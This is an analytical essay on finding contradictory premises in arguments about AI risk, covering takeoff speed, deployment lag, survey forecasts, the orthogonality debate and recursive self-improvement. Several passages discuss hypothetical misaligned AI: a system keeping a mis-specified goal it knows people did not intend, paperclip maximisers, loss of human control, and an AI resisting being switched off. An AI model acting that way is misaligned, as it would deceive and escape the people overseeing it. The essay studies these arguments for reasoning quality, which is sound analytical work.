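# Contradictory capability assumptions in AI risk arguments: how to find them and what to do about them

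## What it means for an AI risk argument to contradict itself

A capability assumption is a premise about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, when it can do it and who is using it. Anyone who argues that AI is dangerous, or that it is not, relies on several such premises. Most arguments also need premises about how quickly people adopt AI, how it affects the economy and who is ahead in building it. An argument contradicts itself when its premises cannot all be true together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made this criticism of arguments for existential risk (extinction, or a loss from which humanity never recovers) in general. Arguments that AI is not dangerous can have the same fault.

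A risk argument is a set of premises and a conclusion about whether AI will cause some harm or how likely that is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts these harms by cause. In misuse, people use AI to cause harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, arise from AI's role in society as a whole. Arguments about these harms need different premises. A misuse argument requires that malicious people have access to a capable system, a misalignment argument requires that a system can act effectively by itself, and an argument about mass unemployment requires that employers have adopted AI. Someone who worries about all of these harms has to accept many premises at once.

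A threat model is narrower than a risk argument. It describes how one particular harm comes about, including who or what causes it, with which capabilities, by which steps and against which defences. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers describe threat modelling for misuse as a search for plausible ways that powerful capabilities could lead to harm, including what a given attacker could do with the systems available. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks companies to lay out the steps an attacker must take, in order, and to state the key assumptions behind them. For catastrophes from very powerful AI, Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits the threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build such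 a system, and a risk model, which explains how the system then leads to disaster. Shah adds that both should use the same notion of the system. For example, a development model that explains how people build a very good office assistant doesn't support a risk model that starts with a scheming AI.

A scenario describes one possible course of events, using assumptions that are all supposed to be true together. *AI 2027*, a well-known example, traces a path from the systems of 2025 to automated AI research. Climate researchers have long included consistency in the definition of a scenario. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, cites a definition that requires a "coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions" about matters such as prices and the rate of technological change.

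### Capability, deployment, economic effect and lead

Much of the trouble starts when an author treats different quantities as one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, separates three stages. A capability exists as soon as some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people have worked the capability into widely used products or routines. Economic effect begins when AI measurably changes productivity or labour markets on a significant scale, and the study also places effects on national security and geopolitics in this stage.

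Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, governments and households. The deployment lag is the time between when a capability first exists in a laboratory and when it is used widely enough to matter. There is no single historical figure for this lag. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. User sign-ups and factory productivity measure different stages, so the stages need to be kept separate. As Sarma and colleagues note, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

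Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, it was 2116. Those dates are old (by early 2026 the median on the forecasting site Metaculus, which sets a lower bar, was about 2033), but the same group's median answers differed by 69 years between the two wordings.

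The capability lead is the gap between the most capable AI system or developer and the next ones. Unlike the other quantities, it is a comparison between actors, and it can shrink while everyone's capability grows. Stories in which one company's system overpowers the rest of the world require a large lead, while those in which rivals cut corners because they are closely matched require a small one.

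### Two meanings of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The two standard ways to describe its speed measure different things.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies AI takeoffs by the clock time between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms people in virtually every domain. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In the current debate, "fast" usually means months or less, and "slow" usually means years or more.

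Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, judges takeoff speed by economic growth instead. By his test, which the research group AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, roughly the world economy's growth rate in recent decades, doubling takes more than twenty years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

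A takeoff can be fast by either measure and slow by the other. Sarma and colleagues describe a future in which AI research speeds itself up inside a laboratory, so that capability rises sharply within months while the economy outside has hardly changed. The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes the reverse case, in which the technology improves gradually and output jumps. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. As an illustration, suppose the AI part starts at 1 percent of output and quadruples every year while the rest stays constant. Total output then goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, with no four-year doubling before that, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. "Slow takeoff" is therefore usable as a premise only if its author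 specifies what is slow.

### Five kinds of conflict

Assumptions are incompatible when they cannot all be true of the same world at the same time, or could all be true only if an unstated premise also held. These conflicts take five forms, which need different repairs.

The simplest kind is plain contradiction, where one premise denies another. For example, an author might assume that nobody outside the developer ever obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a few pages later describe a terrorist group running a copy on its own computers.

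A word can also change its meaning between premises, which logicians call equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a stock example in which the end of life is death and the end of life is happiness, so death is happiness. "End" means the finish in the first premise and the purpose in the second. In an AI version, someone argues that AGI (software that can do most paid work) will exist by 2030 and that AGI (an agent with goals of its own) would resist being switched off. They conclude that a system that resists being switched off will exist by 2030. Each premise may be true in its own sense of "AGI", but the conclusion does not follow, because a system could do most paid work without pursuing goals of its own. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make this kind of objection about the word "intelligence".

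Premises can each sound reasonable and still be numerically inconsistent. For example, an author who wants to reassure readers might grant that AI systems can now complete five-hour tasks and that this length doubles every seven months, but assume that no system will manage a month's work (about 160 hours) within three years. At that rate, the length would double just over five times in three years, reaching more than 170 hours.

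Two premises are in tension, rather than contradictory, if both can be true but each makes the other less likely. For example, someone might assume that AI puts a large share of the workforce out of work within a few years, and also that no voter, union or government does anything to slow its adoption. That could happen, but it needs an explanation, because Sarma and colleagues list labour opposition and political backlash among the things that could slow deployment.

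The last kind of contradiction is in the probabilities people assign to their premises, which can be incoherent even when the premises are compatible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that superintelligent AI will exist before 2035 and a 30 percent chance that it will take over before 2035. These estimates are incoherent because the takeover can't happen unless superintelligent AI exists, so it can't be the more likely of the two.

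### The scope rule

Two premises conflict only if they concern the same actor, the same time and the same place of use. The idea goes back to Aristotle's law of non-contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* words it, a thing cannot both belong and not belong "at the same time to the same thing and in the same respect".

Many apparent contradictions disappear under this rule. "AI can find serious flaws in software" and "AI cannot find serious flaws in software" can both be true if the first is about a developer's unreleased model and the second is about the cheaper product that a hospital's computer department uses. Likewise, a capability can be absent in 2026 and present in 2028, and a system can perform well in a test and badly in a busy office. Aristotle added that a thing can be potentially so and potentially not so, but not actually both.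 It is also consistent to say that a model could run a warehouse and that no warehouse has installed it.

Even under this rule, an argument whose premises have been separated by scope may need a new premise to connect them. In the example of the terrorist group with its copy of the model, if the first premise says only that the developer does not publish the weights, there is no contradiction provided that the group steals them. The argument should then state the theft as a premise, including who steals the weights, when, and how likely this is, so that readers can dispute it.

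### What a contradiction costs

Logicians call an argument valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Oddly, this means that an argument with contradictory premises is always valid but never sound. The textbook chapter *Validity and arguments* gives the example of arguing that Jack is married and Jack is single, so today is Tuesday. The premises can't both be true, so there is no situation in which they are true and the conclusion is false. The same premises would also validly imply that today is Wednesday, and contradictory premises about AI would validly imply both that AI will ruin us and that it is harmless.

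Some sentences in an inconsistent set may be true, but never all of them, as George and Heck explain in *Why does inconsistency entail validity?* (2012). Heck adds that some logicians reject the rule that anything follows from a contradiction and use "paraconsistent" logics instead. The dispute hardly matters for AI risk, since at least one premise about the world is false whichever logic one uses, and the argument as it stands gives its conclusion no support.

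An AI risk argument that contradicts itself may still have a true conclusion. A bad argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is not evidence that it won't. A valid argument also stays valid when someone adds a premise it doesn't need. For example, a proof that Socrates is mortal is still valid if it also mentions that Jo is married. If one of two contradictory premises is unnecessary in this way, the author can delete it and the conclusion will still follow.

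Most arguments about AI are probabilistic, and their premises often conflict by making each other less likely rather than impossible. Suppose two premises each have a 50 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 25 percent. If one being true lowers the chance of the other to 20 percent, the chance that both are true is only 10 percent, and an author who missed the conflict has overstated it by a factor of 2.5.

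There is nothing wrong, however, with a set of scenarios that contradict each other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These cannot all happen, but it is sensible for a government to prepare for each of them. Two authors can also make conflicting forecasts without either of them being inconsistent, so a critic who quotes several people to show that "the AI risk argument" contradicts itself may only be showing that those people disagree.

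One person can use rival premises in the same argument by treating them as separate cases. For example, if takeoff is fast, there will be no time to correct mistakes, and if it is slow, there will be many dangerous systems in many hands, so there is danger either way. This reasoning is consistent, whether or not each step is right. The problem arises when someone combines claims from different cases. Someone might say that disaster will come without warning because capability leaps ahead inside one laboratory, and also that nobody will be able to switch the system off because the whole economy already runs on it. The first claim assumes a fast takeoff and the second a slow one. Both could be true if the economy came to depend on an earlier, weaker system, but the person making the argument has to say so and explain why that dependence was not itself a warning.

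### The order of work

Checking an argument for contradictions starts with writing out its premises, including the unstated ones, and then settling what each term means. Anyone who compares the premises before doing this will mistake differences in wording for contradictions, and will miss real contradictions hidden by the use of one word in different senses.

The next step is to compare the premises in pairs, using the scope rule. Twelve premises make 66 pairs, which is an afternoon's work. But every pair can be consistent even when the whole set is not. For example, suppose that whenever attackers have a model, defenders have it too, that an attack with the model works only on defenders who lack it, and that an attack with the model succeeds. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. The scenario therefore also has to be scored as a whole. One tool for this is cross-impact balance,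 which scores how much the other assumptions in a scenario support or oppose each one.

Probabilities come after that, because a probability means little if its premise is vague or impossible. We have a basis for deciding which premises to drop or repair, and which threats deserve work, only once we have those probabilities.

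## Writing out the premises and fixing what the words mean

Few authors list the premises of an argument about AI risk. Most scatter them among examples and asides, and leave out the ones that seem obvious to them. The easiest way to recover the premises is to write the conclusion as a single sentence, work out what would have to be true for it to follow, and then look for each of those things in the text. A reader who instead notes every claim in order will collect many that the conclusion does not depend on.

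The record of each capability premise should include who has or uses the system, what the system can do, how well it does it, the date, the place of use, and whether the author states the premise or the argument only depends on it. The skill level matters because "can write software" covers both a beginner's script and the work of an expert team. If the author gives no date or actor, the entry should be "not given" rather than a guess, because a premise without a date will seem to fit with almost anything.

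Suppose an opinion article claims that within two years AI will be better than any human at finding flaws in software, so criminal gangs will be able to black out whole cities. The article states one premise, but the conclusion depends on at least three more.

| Actor | Capability and level | Date | Place of use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given ("AI") | Finds software flaws better than any human | Within two years | Not given | Stated |
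| A criminal gang | Has the use of a system that good | Not given | The gang's computers or a rented service | Needed |
| The same gang | Turns the flaws into an attack that cuts a city's power | Not given | The grid's control systems | Needed |
| Grid operators | Have not used similar AI to find and repair the same flaws | Before the attack | The grid's control systems | Needed |

The author makes "AI" the subject of the sentence and so doesn't say who has the system. If the developer has not released it, the author has to explain how a gang gets it. The table has no row about motive because the conclusion is only that gangs will be able to cause a blackout. To conclude that they will cause one, the author would also need the premise that some gang wants to.

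It helps to copy the author's exact wording before paraphrasing it, because a paraphrase can change the premise. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a long-running panel of AI experts, describes an example. The organisers had asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress by 2030 had been rapid, and the average answer was 23 percent. Their report at first gave this as a 23 percent chance that progress would be rapid, which is a different premise, and they corrected it after criticism.

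### Supplying the missing premises

Anyone filling in a missing premise should choose the weakest one that makes the conclusion follow and that the author would probably accept. The blackout argument needs only one gang to have a good enough system, so a critic who adds the premise that every criminal has the best system in the world will refute something the author never relied on. The opposite mistake is to add "if all this is true, then the conclusion is true". That premise would make any argument valid, and it hides the step a reader might want to dispute.

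Arguments that AI is not dangerous need the same treatment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three such arguments from editorials, blog posts and interviews. It does not attribute them to particular critics, because the aim was a plausible version of each line of thought rather than one person's exact view. In the "Distraction Argument", talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms that AI does today. One premise of the reconstruction is that such talk has certain effects, including more hype and investment and more influence for technology executives over policy. Another is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

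That second premise is close to the all-purpose kind, but Swoboda and colleagues break it down. On investment, they ask whether it rose, whether talk of extinction caused the rise, and whether more investment would mean less attention to present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this and think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money could also pay for work on present harms. The argument therefore needs two causal premises that are easy to miss in an editorial.

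To test whether an argument needs a premise, one can assume that the premise is false and the others on the list are true. If the conclusion still follows, the argument doesn't need the premise. The test requires knowing which premises support the conclusion jointly and which belong to separate routes to it. *Why They Disagree*, which maps the reasoning of podcast guests, has an example of each. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues by three parallel routes that people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI. One route relies partly on personal AI assistants that will filter out manipulative messages, and if those assistants never appear, the other two routes are unaffected. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has a single route to the conclusion that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. He compares such control to keeping the most complex software ever written free of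 bugs for a century or more. The comparison relies on an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Without that premise, the comparison gives no reason to think permanent control is impossible.

If the only premise that would complete the argument conflicts with something else the author says, it still belongs on the list. Leaving it out to be charitable would hide a contradiction.

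### What a large-scale extraction found

*Why They Disagree*, by the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, automates this work. It first appeared in December 2025; the figures here come from the September 2026 revision. The researchers used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series with many AI researchers and executives among its guests. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then extracted conclusions and premises from the summaries. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and decided on the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions, usually with four to seven premises each.

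The models sorted the premises into five types, and the blackout argument has an example of each. "Power companies run old software" is a statement of current fact, and "AI will outperform human experts within two years" is a forecast. "A flaw in the control software lets an attacker cut the power" is a causal premise. "A blackout counts as a catastrophe if it lasts a week" is a definition, and "preventing such a blackout is worth slower AI progress" is an evaluation.

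The arguments for 76 percent of the conclusions relied on at least one premise the guest had not stated. Guests stated 95 percent of their forecasts and 91 percent of their facts, but did not state about a third of their causal premises, 40 percent of their definitions and 42.5 percent of their evaluations. Someone extracting premises by hand should expect to find the forecasts and facts in the text, and should look hardest for missing causal premises and definitions.

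The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers. The models judged that 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk could not both be true. The share was 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships, so most of the apparent opponents on relationships were not contradicting each other. The models also searched each conflicting pair for root disagreements, which are those that do not depend on any other disagreement. On existential risk, 40 percent of these were about causes, 26 percent were about forecasts, and 19 percent were about current facts, although facts made up 39 percent of the premises. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Definitions and values came up more often than expected in the debate about relationships, but that sample was small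 and the difference could be due to chance.

LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute came down to three root disagreements out of seven: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the usual history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

These results come from one programme, and one host chose the guests. Two doctoral students checked a sample and accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. That is encouraging, but the students could be satisfied with the models' version even if they would have produced a different list independently. They also worked from the models' summaries, so they could not have noticed a premise that the summaries had left out.

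The method could also hide contradictions within a single argument, because the models fill in unstated premises on the assumption that the speaker means to be coherent. The researchers also excluded pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person. The 40 such pairs on existential risk would be a good place to look for people who contradict themselves, though some guests may have changed their minds between episodes. The five types do not record who has a capability or by what date, so anyone applying the scope rule would first have to add those details to the extracted premises.

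### The substitution test

Once the premises are written down, the reader can list the definitions the author might have in mind for each important term that appears in more than one premise, or in a premise and the conclusion. The reader then substitutes each definition in turn everywhere the term occurs, and checks whether every premise is still plausible and the conclusion still says what the author wants. If at least one definition passes this test, the argument does not depend on a change of meaning. If none does, the argument only seemed to work because it used the term in more than one sense.

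"Existential risk" often needs this test. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, while philosophers usually include permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias. Now suppose someone argues that AI could entrench a permanent dictatorship, that this is an existential risk, and that AI may therefore wipe out humanity. The second step is false on the narrow definition, because a dictatorship needs living subjects. It is true on the broad definition, but then the conclusion does not follow.

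Abbreviations cause similar trouble. "HLMI" stands for human-level or high-level machine intelligence, depending on the survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts it as reached when machines can do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older definition requires only that they carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach this older definition to the results of Grace and colleagues' survey, which makes a forecast about a very demanding milestone look like a forecast about a much easier one.

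A more precise definition leaves less room for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, conditional on it arriving before 2100. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Substituting that definition into an argument about robots replacing builders shows that the forecast does not apply, because the definition covers only non-physical tasks.

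### Does the standard argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) in effect apply a substitution test to the best-known argument for existential risk from AI. The first premise in their reconstruction is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

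They argue that the premise about control relies on general intelligence, meaning the full range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, loss of control is plausible, since people would struggle to control something that outthinks them at everything. But people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, and a machine that far exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too. So it is no longer obvious that such a machine could keep just any goal, such as the stock example of turning the world into paperclips.

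If intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is plausible, because skill at achieving goals can serve any goal, but Müller and Cannon then doubt the premise about control. Programs such as AlphaGo are far better than people at Go and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to think outside the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can work this out could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between the thoughts it can have and those it cannot would look arbitrary.

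They consider two repairs. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. The other is to say that the machine might discover that its goal is wrong and feel no motivation to change. They object that either repair adds a contested premise, which its supporters would have to state and defend. They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

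The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine can reflect on its final goal, but it needs a standard for judging the alternatives, and the standard it has is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and offered it a mountain of paperclips for switching, but only because switching would lead to more paperclips.

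Häggström also points out that calling some thoughts inaccessible to the machine could mean either that it cannot consider them or that it would not come to believe them. A superintelligent Go-playing machine could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If utility means games won, the claim is false and the machine will reject it. If negative utility means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that the claim is true without changing its behavior, because its goal is to win at Go, not to follow the commandments.

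Häggström concedes that this reply fails if a strong form of moral realism is true, namely that objective moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. He is sceptical of this view but cannot rule it out. He also admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal.

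Müller and Cannon's objection fails as a charge of equivocation, because a definition of intelligence they quote themselves, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", works in both premises. AlphaGo is not a counterexample, because it can achieve its goal in only one environment. A system that far surpassed people across many environments would be good at planning, persuasion and acquiring resources, so people could plausibly lose control of it. The definition also doesn't restrict which goals the system has.

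The objection does show that the standard argument needs the premise that reflection would not reliably lead such a system to goals that are safe for people. Müller and Cannon's evidence against this premise is that humans revise their goals. But humans have many conflicting goals, and the fact that they revise them does not show that every capable machine would do the same or that the result would be safe. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept those arguments.

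A shift in the meaning of "can" causes more trouble for some versions of the argument. In the orthogonality thesis, "can" means "can in principle". That is enough to conclude that there is some risk, which is how Häggström reads the conclusion, but not that a superintelligent AI would probably be hostile. The stronger conclusion requires reading "any goal is possible" as "any goal is about equally likely", and developers do not pick goals at random. An argument for a high probability needs further premises about how training gives a system its goals. Häggström estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 percent, but he bases this on a book-length case rather than on these two premises. Müller and Cannon also write that a superintelligence "would" be out of control, but a conclusion about risk needs only "could", so a charitable reconstruction would use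 the weaker word.

### The superintelligence that misreads its instructions

A related complaint is that the superintelligence in these stories is both brilliant and stupid. It can outwit every government on Earth, but when someone asks it for paperclips, it doesn't understand that they would not want their own body used as material. Müller and Cannon mention this complaint under the name "singularity paradox" and quote Yampolskiy, who wrote of the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense".

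The complaint is correct about one version of the story, in which a system understands human intentions better than any person does but causes a disaster because it misunderstood a simple request. The scope rule does not resolve this contradiction, because both premises are about the same system at the same time.

The usual answer is that a system can understand a wish without sharing it, as a fraudster knows that his victims want to keep their savings. In the repaired story, the developers make the mistake by giving the system a different goal from the one they intended. The system later understands exactly what they wanted but still pursues the goal it has. In the list of premises, "the system misunderstands its instructions" is therefore replaced by two premises, one about what the developers do during training and one about what the system does afterwards. These do not conflict, because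 they concern different actors at different times.

With this repair, the author now has to show that training will produce a system that understands what people want without wanting it too. A critic can fairly ask why developers who succeeded in teaching a system what people want would fail to teach it to want the same things. The author may have a good answer, but it will be a claim about training methods and will need its own evidence, because the distinction between understanding a wish and sharing it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

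### The 69-year gap between two survey questions

Forecasts used as premises need the same care. For example, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported two dates from the responses: 2047 for machines that can do every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Given how the researchers worded the questions, none of the gap is deployment lag. In both questions, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Labour counts as fully automated in this survey when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. Sarma and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability.

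Substituting the definitions makes the gap look even stranger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something short and separate, like translating a page, and thought that doing a whole job requires more. In that case the two dates are compatible, but 2047 is not the date when machines could replace workers, and nobody should use it that way in an argument about unemployment.

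Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction, because words like "labour" and "occupation" bring workplaces to mind. If so, part of the gap reflects a belief about deployment lag, but the answers don't show how much. A survey would have to ask the same people both when machines will be able to do every occupation and when employers will have automated them all.

Other differences between the questions could have affected the answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who feared a war could give a later date for occupations without contradicting themselves. The question about full automation came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. This may have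 drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

Framing had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents named the year by which the every-task milestone would have a given probability, while others gave its probability by a given year. The even-chance date was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Changing the form of the question therefore doubled the estimated wait, but this does not explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the headline dates combine both formats.

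The gap has also changed too much between surveys to be a settled belief about lag. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. It also does not show that individual respondents contradicted themselves, since 1,714 people's answers went into the task forecast and only 774 into the occupation forecast.

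AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists a later, fourth round in 2024, and the group has since announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title includes "sooner than we thought". An author who uses the survey's date for tasks as a capability premise should not use its date for occupations as the date of adoption. That requires a separate estimate of how long employers take to put such machines to work.

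## Checking the assumed speed of AI progress

Suppose an author gives a date for one capability, a later date for a more advanced one, and a reason to expect the progress in between. A reader can check whether these premises are consistent by calculating the rate of progress the dates imply and comparing it with the rate the reason supports.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the METR figures in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Suppose an article claims that the best system can do 40-hour tasks, that the recent trend will continue, and that within twelve months AI will do 2,000-hour projects,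 about a year's work for one person. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes between five and six doublings, or about two years at the recent pace. The claims are inconsistent, so the author has to drop one of them or explain why the doublings will speed up. The estimate also depends on the period used to measure the trend. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, and at that pace the same progress would take about three years.

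The most common reason for expecting faster doublings is that AI will speed up AI research.

### The research feedback loop

AI companies already use AI to help develop its successors. If those successors are better at research, they may produce the next improvement sooner. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. This feedback loop speeds up progress only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

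*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even AI that does all the research could fail to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, defined as one that continues without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

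Whether software progress speeds up when AI does the research depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and cumulative research input is all the research effort so far. Suppose that AI supplies all the research input, so that twice the efficiency means twice as much research each month. Cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double once. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but the AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long.

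Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r at 2, the next four take about 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months, so efficiency grows 32-fold in about 17 months. With r at 0.7, the next four take about 8, 11, 15 and 20 months, so the same growth takes about 59 months. With r at 2, even an endless series of doublings would finish in under 21 months. This is why people call it an explosion, though physical limits would stop the series.

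The formula assumes that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work. Duplication makes the doubling times change less from one to the next, but the threshold for r is still 1.

An r below 1 does not rule out "superintelligence within months". Assume, only for illustration, that superintelligence requires five doublings. They could fit into six months with r at 0.7 if the first took 18 days, or with r at 2 if the first took about nine weeks. Either would be much faster than the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means it halved about every nine months. An author who expects an explosion within months therefore has to give r, the length of the first doubling and the number of doublings that superintelligence requires,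 though nobody knows that number.

Tadepalli collects published estimates of r and adds a new one. The last column below gives the formula's result for each central estimate, again assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| What the estimate is based on | Central r | Range | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 41 months |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly when running (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 27 months |
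| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 24 months |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 23 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 17 months |

Four of the five ranges include 1. Across Tadepalli's range, five doublings could take anywhere from 15 months to more than 25 years. Anyone who treats an explosion or its absence as established is claiming to know r far more precisely than these estimates allow.

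### Doing more of the research, and doing it more cheaply

So far the example has assumed that AI does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Standard models merge the two, which leads to a conclusion Tadepalli finds implausible, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

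In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which holds up everything else. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks without gaining any more AI researchers. Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. If a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and most research tasks are short, then each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. After removing the progress that came from more computing power, the estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency, at 1.07, is barely above the threshold. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and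 an explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent probability, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the data come from past AI development. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. Anyone who argues for an explosion by citing only the growing list of tasks AI can do therefore leaves out the premise most likely to fail.

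### When computing power limits experiments

AI systems that do AI research also need chips to test their ideas. The claim that computing power limits how many experiments a company can run is therefore in tension with the claim that superintelligence will follow within months of AI taking over AI research. If every advance requires an experiment that the company has no spare chips to run, faster AI researchers will mostly spend more time waiting for chips.

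For example, suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for thinking and coding and six for running experiments. AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would cut the project to six weeks, which is only 1.67 times as fast.

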